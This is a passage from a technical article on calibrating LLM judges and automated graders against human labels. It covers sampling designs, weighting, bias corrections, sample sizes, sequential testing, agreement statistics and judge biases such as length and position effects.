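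The test on real data was harder, because nobody knew whether the errors were independent. It used 1,412 online complaints in China to estimate how an accusation against prefecture officials affects whether a complaint gets passed up to superiors. With expert labels for every complaint, the coefficient was −1.04, which served as the benchmark. Using one language model's labels at a time gave coefficients from −1.87 to −0.39. Egami and Shin's method, which combined three models' labels and used no expert labels, gave −0.84. A method that used 500 expert labels gave −1.28. In repeated resampling, the 95% intervals from Egami and Shin's method contained the benchmark 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the method that used expert labels. Egami and Shin's method therefore recovered much of what the experts would have contributed, but its intervals were too narrow, perhaps partly because two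 of the three models were versions of GPT-4.

Researchers can partly test the independence assumption if they have four or more labels, which give them more facts than unknowns. The test can expose a contradiction, but passing it does not establish independence. If every label wrongly accepts the same bad outputs, the patterns look much as they would if those outputs were good, and the estimate moves towards 55% again. Egami and Shin advise collecting at least a small set of gold-standard labels whenever independence is in serious doubt. With a random sample of these labels, an evaluator can test the assumption directly and correct the result without assuming independence.

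## Choosing which items humans label, and how many

Even accurate human labels produce a wrong calibration if the labelled outputs do not represent the deployment set. If the whole deployment set already exists, an evaluator can ensure that the labelled outputs are representative by selecting them at random from it. No sampling method can ensure this for outputs that a future model has not yet written.

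### Random draws and strata

In a simple random draw of 200 from the running example's 10,000 outputs, every output has the same 2% chance of selection. The sample then differs from the deployment set only by chance, even in features nobody recorded, and these differences shrink as the sample grows. The human pass rate, sensitivity and specificity calculated from it need no correction. But small groups get few labels. If one of several models wrote 1% of the outputs, people would label about two of its answers.

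In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the deployment set into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each one. The outputs can be grouped by model, topic or grader verdict. If each stratum gets labels in proportion to its size, every output still has the same chance of selection, so the results don't need weighting. In the running example, humans would label 120 of the 6,000 outputs the grader passed and 80 of the 4,000 it failed. Fixing these numbers reduces sampling error. The 95% margin of error on the human pass rate falls from 6.9 points to 5.5. A simple random draw would need 320 labels to match that. The only drawback is that the grader has to score every output before labelling starts.

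Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found similar gains on real data. They took datasets that people had already labelled in full, hid the labels, and revealed only those for the outputs each sampling method selected. The data comprised three collections of human preferences between answers, plus 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. Their reference method divided the outputs into ten bands by grader score and labelled a quarter of the outputs, in proportion to band size. Without the bands, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and it more than doubled for over half of the 19 systems. Using too many strata can make the estimate worse. With only 100 labels, dividing each of one dataset's four task groups into ten bands produced 40 strata, 30 of which had just two labels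 each, and five bands worked better.

### Unequal chances and the weights they require

Evaluators often have good reasons to label a larger share of items from some groups than from others. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a check of a language-model judge on 15 answers from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's possible scores. This tests the judge as thoroughly on weak models and rare scores as on strong models and common scores. But as the paper acknowledges, the resulting agreement figures apply to that sample, not to the judge's average agreement over the whole benchmark.

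To estimate results for the whole set, the evaluator weights each label by one divided by its output's chance of selection. Suppose people label 160 of the grader's 6,000 passes and only 40 of its 4,000 fails, because the evaluator suspects that the grader passed some bad answers. Each labelled pass then represents 37.5 outputs, and each labelled fail represents 100. If people find 120 good outputs among the passes and 5 among the fails, the unweighted share of good outputs in the sample is 125 out of 200, or 62.5%. The weighted total is 120 × 37.5 + 5 × 100 = 5,000 good outputs out of 10,000, or 50%.

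| 200 labels | From passes / fails | Raw human pass rate | Weighted human pass rate | 95% margin after weighting | Misclassification correction without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 120 / 80 | 50% | 50% | 6.9 points | 50% |
| Proportional strata | 120 / 80 | 50% | 50% | 5.5 points | 50% |
| More passes | 160 / 40 | 62.5% | 50% | 5.7 points | 16% |
| More fails | 40 / 160 | 25% | 50% | 8.3 points | 100% |

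The last column gives the estimate if the evaluator omits the weights and inverts the pass-rate formula with the sample's raw sensitivity and specificity. When people label more passes, the sample contains 125 good outputs, of which the grader passed 120, so its sensitivity appears to be 0.96. The grader failed only 35 of the 75 bad outputs, so its specificity appears to be 0.47. Applying the weights returns sensitivity to 0.9 and specificity to 0.7.

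The evaluator doesn't need weights here to estimate the share of good outputs within each verdict. The evaluator still samples the passes at random, so about 75% of the sampled passes are good, whatever the sample size. A correction that starts from the verdict can use that percentage directly.

### Where extra labels help

Labels are most useful where human verdicts vary. If people would pass every output in a stratum, a few labels are enough to show that. The classical rule, Neyman allocation, assigns labels to each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels. In the running example, this rule would select 132 passes and 68 fails, and the margin would shrink only from 5.5 points to 5.4.

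The gain can be larger, but the standard deviations are unknown before people have labelled anything. Using the grader's own uncertainty instead can either reduce or increase the error. When Liu and colleagues set quotas this way, the error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by up to 49.5%, and rose for the other six, by up to 71.7%. In the worst case, the grader rated the answers in its top band as almost certainly good, so the rule cut that band's quota from 25 labels to five, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. Making the grader's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations.

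*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports a more favourable case, in which a small model's uncertainty guided the testing of a larger one. Proportional allocation reduced error to 91% of that from a simple random sample, and the uncertainty-based rule reduced it to 84%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that unequal allocation saves the most labels when the language model predicts human ratings well on some dimensions and badly on others.

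Human labels from a small pilot can replace the grader's confidence as the guide to where the remaining labels go. Choi and colleagues label ten outputs per stratum for this purpose. They add half a success and half a failure to each stratum's result, because a stratum with ten correct outputs out of ten would otherwise appear to have no variation and get too few further labels. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, quotas that blended pilot results with the grader's scores reduced the error for 17 of 19 systems, but on the preference data the same blending helped in only one of eight configurations. Using a pilot to guide later sampling can also distort the final result. When Liu and colleagues pooled the pilot labels with the rest, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Proportional strata are therefore a safer default than oversampling until there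 is evidence about where people's verdicts vary.

### Why the grader can be arbitrarily wrong

Known selection probabilities also allow an evaluator to combine the human labels with all 10,000 grader scores without trusting the grader. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version of this design-based supervised learning. They wrote it for social scientists who use language models to code documents. Each output gets an adjusted value:

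adjusted value = grader's score + (human label − grader's score) / selection probability

The second term applies only to outputs that people labelled. All the others keep the grader's score.

With 200 random labels, the selection probability is 0.02. A bad output that the grader passed gets an adjusted value of 1 + (0 − 1)/0.02 = −49, and a good output that it failed gets 50. These values are meaningless for a single output, but only their average matters. The sample should contain about 30 wrong passes and 10 wrong fails. Their net effect is to subtract 1,000 from the grader's 6,000 passes, which leaves 5,000, or 50% of the 10,000 outputs.

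This works in general because the grader's score cancels out, however wrong it is. Suppose people label an output with probability π. If they label it, the correction is (label − score)/π, and otherwise it is zero. Averaged over all possible draws, the correction is π × (label − score)/π, which equals label − score, so adding the score back gives the human label. For example, if a grader passes all 10,000 outputs and the sample contains about 100 bad ones, the correction subtracts about 100 × 50 = 5,000 passes, leaving about 5,000.

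A bad grader makes the adjusted estimate less precise but does not bias it. Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 classification tasks, with 100 human labels each. On a misinformation task, the language model was right 78% of the time, and the share estimated from its labels alone was off by 9 points. The adjusted estimate was unbiased and had a root mean squared error of 4.3 points, against 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a toxicity task, the model was right only 57% of the time, and its own estimate was off by 35 points. The adjusted estimate was again unbiased, but its error of 4.9 points was barely below the 5.0 for the human labels alone.

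Official statisticians have long relied on the same principle. In *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026) treat every value in the population as fixed and the selection of the sample as the only source of randomness, so they don't need a correct model of the population. They add that the correction is exactly unbiased only if the predictions come from a model trained on other data. A ready-made grader meets this condition. If the evaluator instead fits a scoring model to the human labels, Egami and colleagues propose splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the rest, which removes the bias in large samples.

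Each item's probability of being selected for labeling must be known and above zero. Suppose the grader passes 6,000 of 10,000 outputs and people check only passes. They find that 75% are good, so they estimate that 4,500 outputs, or 45% of the total, are good. The true figure is 50% because another 500 good outputs are among the fails, and checking more passes won't correct the estimate. Very small probabilities also cause trouble, because one surprising label with a weight of 1,000 can swing the whole result.

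### Samples of convenience

Many calibration sets consist of old audits, user complaints or hand-picked examples. Chrome for Developers' guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests collecting pairs from production logs, writing them by hand or generating them with a language model. It recommends including more failures than passes, such as 20 failures and 10 passes. This is a sensible way to find faults in a rubric, which is the guide's purpose, but a poor basis for claims about a deployment set. The running example's grader would agree with people on 77% of a set with that mix, but on 88% of a deployment set in which 90% of outputs were good. It would therefore meet the guide's suggested target of 85% agreement only on the deployment set.

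Without selection probabilities, the evaluator can't weight the items and has to assume something about how they got into the file. If selection depended only on whether an output was good, the grader's sensitivity and specificity carry over to the deployment set. If it depended only on the grader's verdict, the share of good outputs within each verdict carries over. Complaint files may fit neither assumption, because people complain about bad answers that the grader passed. If such a file includes wrong passes at twice the rate of everything else, the grader's specificity appears to be 0.54 instead of 0.70, and the corrected pass rate is 32%.

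An evaluator can try to estimate the selection probabilities from recorded features such as topic and length. Egami and colleagues explain that this usually requires the statistical models of both the labels and the selection to be correct and to become accurate fast enough as the data grow. A design with known selection probabilities does not depend on either condition. Old files are still useful for writing the rubric and training raters, but a modest random sample from the deployment set is a better basis for calibration.

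### How many labels are enough

The Chrome guide calls for 30 to 50 labelled pairs and a separate final test of 20. Samples this small would leave wide margins of error even if they were drawn at random. With 20 good items, an observed sensitivity of 0.9 has a margin of about ±0.13. If a grader agrees with people on 17 of the 20 test items, its long-run agreement could plausibly be from 64% to 95%.

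The uncertainty grows when these figures go into the misclassification correction, because the correction divides by Youden's J. Lee and colleagues give the variance that the calibration set contributes:

variance = [(1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / bad items + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / good items] / J²

Here t is the true pass rate. For the running example, with labels split equally between good and bad outputs, the 95% margins are:

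| Labels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±0.13 | ±0.20 | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±0.08 | ±0.13 | ±13 points |
| 200 | ±0.06 | ±0.09 | ±9 points |
| 640 | ±0.03 | ±0.05 | ±5 points |

Forty labels are enough to detect a nearly useless grader, but not to distinguish a pass rate of 50% from one of 60%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. Correcting the grader's pass rate also gives a wider margin than simply averaging the same number of random human labels, but in return the correction still works when the calibration and deployment sets have different pass rates.

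Lee and colleagues also give a more encouraging figure of about 200 labels for an interval shorter than ten points. That figure comes from a case where this same grader passes 30% of outputs, the share it would pass if none were good. Their method cuts the interval off at zero, which shortens it. At a true pass rate of 50%, 200 labels give an interval about 18 points long.

### Dividing labels between good and bad outputs

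The variance formula has separate terms for good and bad items, so the split between them matters. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the shortest interval:

bad items / good items = (1 / grader's pass rate − 1) × √(false-pass rate / false-fail rate)

The false-pass rate is 1 − specificity, and the false-fail rate is 1 − sensitivity. In the running example these are 0.3 and 0.1, and the grader passes 60% of outputs. The ratio of bad to good outputs to label is therefore 0.667 × √3, or about 1.15, so 200 labels cover 107 bad outputs and 93 good ones. The bad outputs get more labels because the grader makes more mistakes on them.

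The derivation assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, which is not true here. Minimising the variance formula directly gives 79 good and 121 bad outputs. The choice of split hardly matters in this case, since the margin is 8.9 points with an equal split and 8.8 with either the rule or the exact optimum. It matters more when most outputs are good. At a true pass rate of 90%, the rule gives about 150 good and 50 bad, which reduces the margin from 8.9 points with an equal split to 7.5. But a simple random draw would contain about 180 good and 20 bad and give a margin of 7.4. Lee and colleagues show that their rule beats an equal split, but in both these examples it improves little or not at all on a random draw.

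The rule is also hard to follow in practice, because nobody knows which outputs are good until people have labelled them. To find 50 bad outputs in a set that is 90% good, people would have to read about 500. Choosing outputs by the grader's verdict would find bad ones faster, but the evaluator would then have to weight the labels to correct for that selection, and the variance formula behind the rule would no longer apply.

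The rule also requires the error rates that the calibration is supposed to measure. Lee and colleagues first estimate them from a pilot of ten good and ten bad items, and pull the estimates slightly towards one half to avoid extremes. If the grader is right on nine of the good items and seven of the bad ones, their procedure assigns 103 labels to good outputs and 97 to bad, which reverses the intended imbalance. If it instead gets all ten good items right, the split is 86 and 114. A pilot this small can guard against a badly lopsided calibration set, but its estimates are too imprecise for fine-tuning a nearly equal split.

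### Labelling until the answer is precise enough

An evaluator who doesn't know how many labels will be needed may prefer to label one output at a time and stop once the answer is clear. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable under this procedure because their 95% guarantee applies to one look at a sample whose size did not depend on the results. Each additional look raises the chance of a false conclusion. If the evaluator tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%.

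Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough can also fail. If the true pass rate is 90%, there is a 35% chance that the first ten outputs all pass. The textbook interval then has zero width, so the evaluator stops and reports 100% with no margin of error.

Methods that remain valid whenever labelling stops are called anytime-valid, and many of them use imaginary bets. To test the claim that at most half of the outputs are good, a gambler starts with one unit and repeatedly stakes half of the current wealth, at even odds, on the next random output being good. A good output multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a bad one by 0.5. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the wealth after each label and reject the claim once it reaches 20, for example after eight good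 outputs in a row. To get an interval for the pass rate, the evaluator runs such bets against every possible rate and keeps the rates for which the wealth has not reached 20. This interval can be updated after each label.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, build intervals of this kind from language-model scores and human labels. Their method uses earlier labels to learn which items human verdicts vary most on, and sends more of those items to people. Every item keeps a minimum chance of selection, which prevents extreme weights. In simulations, choosing items on which several language models disagreed did markedly worse than choosing at random, because disagreement among models poorly predicted variation in human labels.

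An interval that stays valid whenever labeling stops is wider than one calculated only once, at the end. In a simulation with a target of 2,000 human labels, Gao and colleagues' interval was 0.054 wide in its anytime-valid form and 0.034 wide when calculated once at the end. They also estimated how often a language model agreed with human preferences on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. The true figure was about 62%. Their method needed about 870 human labels to reach a width of 0.10, compared with 1,100 for the next-best method. But a simple random sample of about 360, with the size fixed in advance, would give an ordinary interval of that width. An evaluator who can choose a target precision in advance will usually do better to calculate the sample size and keep to it.

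Sequential labelling is more attractive for yes-or-no decisions, because the number of labels needed depends on a difference that is unknown at the start. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, consider a developer who must decide whether an update has improved a model's accuracy, worsened it or left it within a tolerance. In their simulations, their method needed between 23 and 1,535 labels, depending on the size of the change, the accuracy of the grader and how often the two versions gave different answers.

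Their results also show that a sampling design that works well for a fixed number of labels can work badly for sequential testing. Neyman allocation rarely selects items about which the grader is confident, so a human label that contradicts the grader on one of them carries an enormous weight. The gambler has to keep every bet small enough to survive such a surprise, so the evidence builds up slowly even if none occurs. On average, Neyman allocation needed 6.5 times as many labels as Zhou and colleagues' design. In their hardest case, the number of labels it needed rose as the grader improved, from 1,426 with a 93.3% accurate grader to 2,743 with a 99.9% accurate one. Uniform random sampling, with the grader's scores used only to correct the estimate, needed 1.16 times as many labels as their design.

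## Fitting the scorer and testing whether it predicts the human labels

With sound labels on a representative sample, an evaluator can fit a rule that turns each grader score into an expected human label. This is possible even if the scores carry no information about the labels. Suppose a grader passed and failed the running example's outputs at random. Half of the outputs it passed and half of those it failed would be good, so the rule would assign 0.5 to every output, and the average would match the true pass rate of 50%. A correct average therefore does not establish the indicator assumption, that the grader's scores carry enough information about the human label.

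### From scores to expected labels

For a grader that returns only pass or fail, the rule is a table with two entries. In the running example, 4,500 of the grader's 6,000 passes are good, and so are 500 of its 4,000 fails, so a pass becomes 0.75 and a fail becomes 0.125. Over all outputs, these values average 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.50.

A grader that gives marks on a scale leaves more choice. Suppose the marks run from 1 to 5 and people have labelled 40 outputs at each mark:

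| Grader's mark | Passed by people | Straight line | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 43% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The best-fitting straight line is 0.19 × mark − 0.14. Fitting it means estimating only two numbers, so it is fairly stable when labels are scarce, but it assumes that each extra mark raises the pass rate by the same amount. Here it predicts that people would pass 43% of the outputs marked 3, but they passed only 25%. On some scales, a line also predicts pass rates below 0 or above 1. Statisticians often fit an S-shaped logistic curve to pass/fail labels instead, because it stays between 0 and 1.

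Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher mark never means a lower chance of a pass. Where the observed pass rates break that order, it merges neighbouring marks and gives them their combined rate. For example, if people passed 12 of the 40 outputs marked 2 (30%) and 10 of the 40 marked 3 (25%), both marks would get 22 out of 80, or 27.5%. The result is a step function, and its end steps can be too extreme when there are few labels. If only three outputs had the top mark and people passed all three, the function would give every output with that mark a 100% chance of a pass.

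The rule can also use features of the output besides the grader's score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends first fitting a flexible regression on the score and features such as response length, then ranking the outputs by its predictions and fitting an isotonic regression to the ranks. The isotonic regression makes the average prediction on the calibration set equal the average label, regardless of the first regression's predictions. Adding response length improved the method's ranking accuracy.

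Some of the extra inputs can come from the grader itself. In *SAJA*, Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a language model rate each output on several parts of a rubric in a single call, then fit a small model that turns those ratings into a human-like score. On the SummEval news summaries, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.60 with one rating to 0.74 with several. An open nine-billion-parameter model reached 0.70 with this method, while the much larger GPT-4.1 reached 0.60 without it. This fits Lauderdale's advice to put better indicators first.

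*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a regression called Bridge. It assumes that human ratings come from a hidden quality score, with cutoffs that separate one rating from the next. The grader's hidden score is the human score, rescaled, plus weighted features such as length. The evaluator works out the grader's hidden score from the probability the grader gives each rating, then uses human ratings to estimate the cutoffs, the rescaling and the feature weights.

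The test of Bridge used six language-model judges, about 2,780 rated answers from BigGen Bench and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. In each of ten random splits, a fifth of each dataset was set aside for testing and the model was fitted on 20 to 320 labels. Even without added features, Bridge predicted the human ratings better than the judges' raw probabilities did. It also matched or beat an ordinary logistic regression on those probabilities, with the clearest advantage on BigGen Bench. Putting labelled examples into the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison. Adding features could improve Bridge's predictions, but most of the gain came from correcting how the judges used the rating scale. An evaluator with a few dozen labels should therefore start with a simple map from the judge's output to the human labels, and add features only when there are enough labels to estimate their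 effects.

### Separate labels for tuning, fitting and testing

Evaluators use human labels to improve the grader's prompt, to fit the map, and to test how well the mapped scores predict labels. If they use the same labels for all three, the test will overstate how well the mapped scores predict new labels.

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 wordings of a prompt on the same 50 labelled outputs, and each wording would agree with the human labels 80% of the time in the long run. If the wordings err independently, the best one will agree on about 90% of the 50 outputs by luck. With 200 labelled outputs, the best one would still agree on about 85%. Real wordings share many errors, so luck usually inflates the best score by less than this, but the evaluator needs fresh labels to measure by how much.

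*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) splits its human-labelled outputs sensibly, with 540 for tuning the judge's prompt and another 108 held out. The researchers labelled them without seeing the judge's initial scores or which model had written each output. They then compared five judges on both samples, using four models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human labels on both samples, but it cost too much to use on the full dataset, so they chose Kimi K3. Choosing the best judge on held-out labels can slightly overstate its agreement, though much less with five candidates than with dozens of prompts. Both samples also had a deliberately balanced mix of models, languages and initial scores, so the agreement figures would need weighting to represent the full dataset.

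Some test sets are too small to show whether a judge has improved. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) drew examples for the judge's prompt from 20 labelled samples and used ten as the test set. The judge's average alignment with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86. With only ten test samples, one sample going from complete disagreement to complete agreement would raise the average by 0.10.

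The evaluator has to finalize the grader's prompt before fitting the map, because small changes to the prompt can alter the grader's error rates, and the map would then no longer apply. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the answers fixed and varied only the balance of accepted and rejected examples in the judge's prompt. A skew towards accepted examples raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on NExT-QA and 15.6 points on MSVD-QA, two question-answering benchmarks, without improving agreement with people. An equal skew towards rejected examples left the judge close to the human consensus.

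Cross-fitting makes fuller use of the labels by using each one for both fitting and testing. The evaluator divides the labelled outputs into, say, five parts, fits the map on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been tested. With 250 labels, for example, an evaluator could use 50 to tune the prompt and cross-fit on the other 200. Each map would be fitted on 160 labels, and all 200 would be used for testing. Answers to the same question should stay in the same part, or the map will be tested on items that closely resemble the ones it was fitted on. Cross-fitting does not protect the test if somebody tuned the prompt while looking at all 250 labels, because every part has then already influenced the grader.

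Hand-picked labels will do for tuning, but not for fitting or testing.

### Statistics that show whether a grader is informative

Raw agreement, the figure evaluators report most readily, is misleading when most outputs deserve the same verdict. The table applies the running example's grader, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, to two sets of outputs.

| | 50% of outputs good | 95% of outputs good |
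|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 80% | 89% |
| Agreement if the grader passed everything | 50% | 95% |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Correlation with human labels | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Agreement is higher on the second set even though the grader is no better, and a program that passed everything would agree with the human labels more often than the grader does. J is the same in both columns because it depends on the error rates within good outputs and within bad outputs, not on how many of each there are. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or (J + 1) / 2. It ranks graders the same way J does, but a useless grader scores 0.5 instead of 0.

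Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend these two measures for choosing a grader, and give an example from their work at Meta. Two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contained one. Judge A found 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses. Judge B found 57% and cleared 92%. B had the higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but A had the higher J (0.61 to 0.49). A judge that never reported a violation would have had an accuracy of 0.92.

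Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge for comparing models. A has the higher J, which measures how much of a true difference between models remains in the raw rates, but it also raises many more false alarms, which make its measured rate noisier. On their figures, these two effects nearly cancel, so B would need only about 2% more graded responses than A to detect the same small difference. The correlations with the gold labels, 0.43 for A and 0.42 for B, reflect this. J is the better guide to how much a grader shrinks differences, but an evaluator choosing between graders should also look at the correlation.

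In a simulation of 100,000 choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But the simulation drew each judge's error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than chance. Real candidates usually have more similar error rates, so choosing the right statistic may help less.

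Kappa's correction for chance agreement can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges with human labels on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51.

It helps to compare the grader with a rule that doesn't use the output's text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three language models and two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing any text. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant replies, a rule that always gave the same rating matched 60% of the human labels, while the three language models matched 39% to 55%. On a set of long answers to questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit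 user had written the answer was right 68% of the time, and no judge did significantly better. Agreement alone wouldn't show whether a grader in that position was reading the answers carefully or just recognising ChatGPT's style.

The same grader can also be informative on one task and nearly useless on another. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored samples of participants' work without knowing which model had helped produce it or what score the judge had given it. The judge's scores correlated with the average of theirs at 0.58 for image generation, 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for inventing acronyms, so the overall average of 0.30 describes none of these tasks well.

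These statistics need margins of error too. With 100 good and 100 bad outputs, the running example's J of 0.60 has a 95% margin of about ±0.11. The lowest J that Fiedler measured was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so that grader may have done no better than chance.

### How a calibrated scorer hides a difference

An imperfect grader shrinks a true difference between models, and a table of expected labels can shrink it further. If two models have true pass rates of 50% and 60%, the running example's grader gives them raw pass rates of 60% and 66%, which reduces the gap from 10 points to 6.

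The evaluator now applies the table fitted on the first model, in which a pass counts as 0.75 and a fail as 0.125. The first model gets its correct 0.50. The second gets

0.66 × 0.75 + 0.34 × 0.125 = 0.5375

so the gap is down to 3.75 points. Calibration has made the comparison worse.

The grader keeps a fraction J = 0.6 of the true gap. Changing an output's grade from fail to pass raises its expected label by 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625, so the table keeps 0.625 of the remaining gap. Together they keep 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375 of the true gap.

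That product is the squared correlation between verdicts and labels. J is the slope of a line that predicts the verdict from the label, and 0.625 is the slope of a line that predicts the label from the verdict:

J = covariance / variance of labels = 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6

table slope = covariance / variance of verdicts = 0.15 / 0.24 = 0.625

J × table slope = covariance² / (variance of labels × variance of verdicts) = 0.375

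The last expression is the definition of a squared correlation. The raw pass rate therefore multiplies a true difference by J, while averaging the fitted labels multiplies it by the squared correlation. For a pass/fail grader with positive J whose pass rate is at least as variable as the labels, the squared correlation is never larger than J and is usually well below it.

 The two entries in such a table can never differ by more than 1, so applying it cannot widen a gap.

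Fitting the table on both models together doesn't solve the problem. With equal numbers of outputs from each, a pass would count as 0.786 and a fail as 0.149. The models would get 53.1% and 56.9%, which average to the correct 55%, so the scorer is calibrated on average but loses most of the difference between the models. This happens because a verdict is only weak evidence about an output, so the scorer moves each output's score towards the overall average, which brings the two models' scores closer together. The misclassification correction avoids this by dividing the raw gap of 6 points by J, which restores the full 10.

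The loss can be much greater with real scores. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) analysed 480 answers scored by both GPT-4.1-nano, the cheap judge, and GPT-5, the trusted reference used in place of people. The correlation between their scores was 0.39, and 61% of the cheap judge's scores were exactly 0.85. The squared correlation is 0.15, so if the two sets of scores follow the same straight-line relation for every model, a fitted line would shrink a true difference of 10 points to 1.5.

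Sood suggests using such a judge to decide which of two answers is better rather than how good each one is. When two answers had different judge scores, the higher-scoring one was also better according to the reference 73.6% of the time, but most of those pairs were answers to different questions. Among pairs of answers to the same question, the judge gave different scores to 26 and was right on 22. It was right on all 18 pairs that involved a model set up to be unhelpful, but on only four of the other eight. These results show that the judge can spot a bad answer, but not that it can tell which of two reasonable answers is better.

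### Weak and contaminated indicators

Knox, Lucas and Cho (2022), in *Testing Causal Theories with Learned Proxies*, give three reasons why a measure can depart from the concept it is meant to measure. It may miss part of the concept, contain random noise, or respond systematically to something else. A grader with the first two faults is a weak indicator, and it makes real differences harder to detect if its errors are unrelated to what the evaluator compares. A grader that responds to something other than quality is a contaminated indicator, and it can show differences in quality that do not exist.

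Suppose that half of the running example's outputs are long and half are short, and that length has nothing to do with quality. The grader favours long outputs:

| | Long outputs | Short outputs | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Share of passes that are good | 67% | 89% | 75% |
| Share of fails that are good | 0% | 18% | 12.5% |

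The last column is the same as before, so J, the correlation and the fitted table do not reveal the problem. Suppose two models are both good half the time, but one writes long outputs 80% of the time and the other 20%. The grader passes 69% of the first model's outputs and 51% of the second's. The ordinary table only reduces this false gap from 18 points to 11. A table with separate entries for long and short outputs gives both models the correct 50%.

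To find contamination, an evaluator has to compare grader and human scores on the same outputs, because a judge that gives longer answers higher scores may share that preference with people. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that the association between length and judges' scores effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores. The same regression still showed that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs. In contrast, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of models' verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with raw length, and human ratings only 0.44.

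Maia Polo and colleagues added features to Bridge and found that, on both BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena, all six judges scored long answers lower than people did, relative to other answers. On Chatbot Arena the judges also valued creative and engaging answers less than people did, and bold text more. These are associations, and the researchers did not vary the answers' length. But they show that a fixed penalty for length is risky, because it would widen the gap between a judge and people if the judge already undervalued long answers. A regression on human labels can correct the judge's scores in either direction.

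*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a regression framework for this kind of analysis. It models each score as the result of who graded the answer, which model wrote it, and optionally which question it answered and how long it was. In the main example, two models each answer 50 questions, and a person and a language model both score all 100 answers from 1 to 10. A term for the grader captures its overall strictness, which does little harm to a comparison if it applies equally to both models. A separate term for each pairing of grader and model shows whether a grader is more generous to one model than another, which would contaminate the comparison.

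The framework can also explain poor agreement. In another example, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that allows for chance, was below zero. Alpha rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's average strictness from the model's predictions, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness rather than noise. The fitted model also gives the uncertainty of each effect, which matters with only 100 answers. All the data in the paper are simulated, so the examples show what the regression can separate when its assumptions hold, but they don't measure how biased real graders are.

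Evaluators can reduce some contamination before fitting the scorer, for instance by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Using a more capable judge also reduces contamination but doesn't eliminate it. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapped the order of answers in LLMBar, a benchmark of difficult comparisons. The swap changed 32% of the verdicts of the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 15% of those of the more capable MiniMax-M2.7.

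Group-wise calibration tries to remove several kinds of contamination at once. An ordinary calibration map makes scores match human labels on average across all outputs, while a group-wise map must also make them match within each group, such as pairs in which the first answer is longer. The October 2026 paper *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* applies this to pairwise comparisons with a method called CaLLM, which gives a correction model the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. The correction model searches for groups in which the confidence is systematically wrong, so nobody has to list them beforehand.

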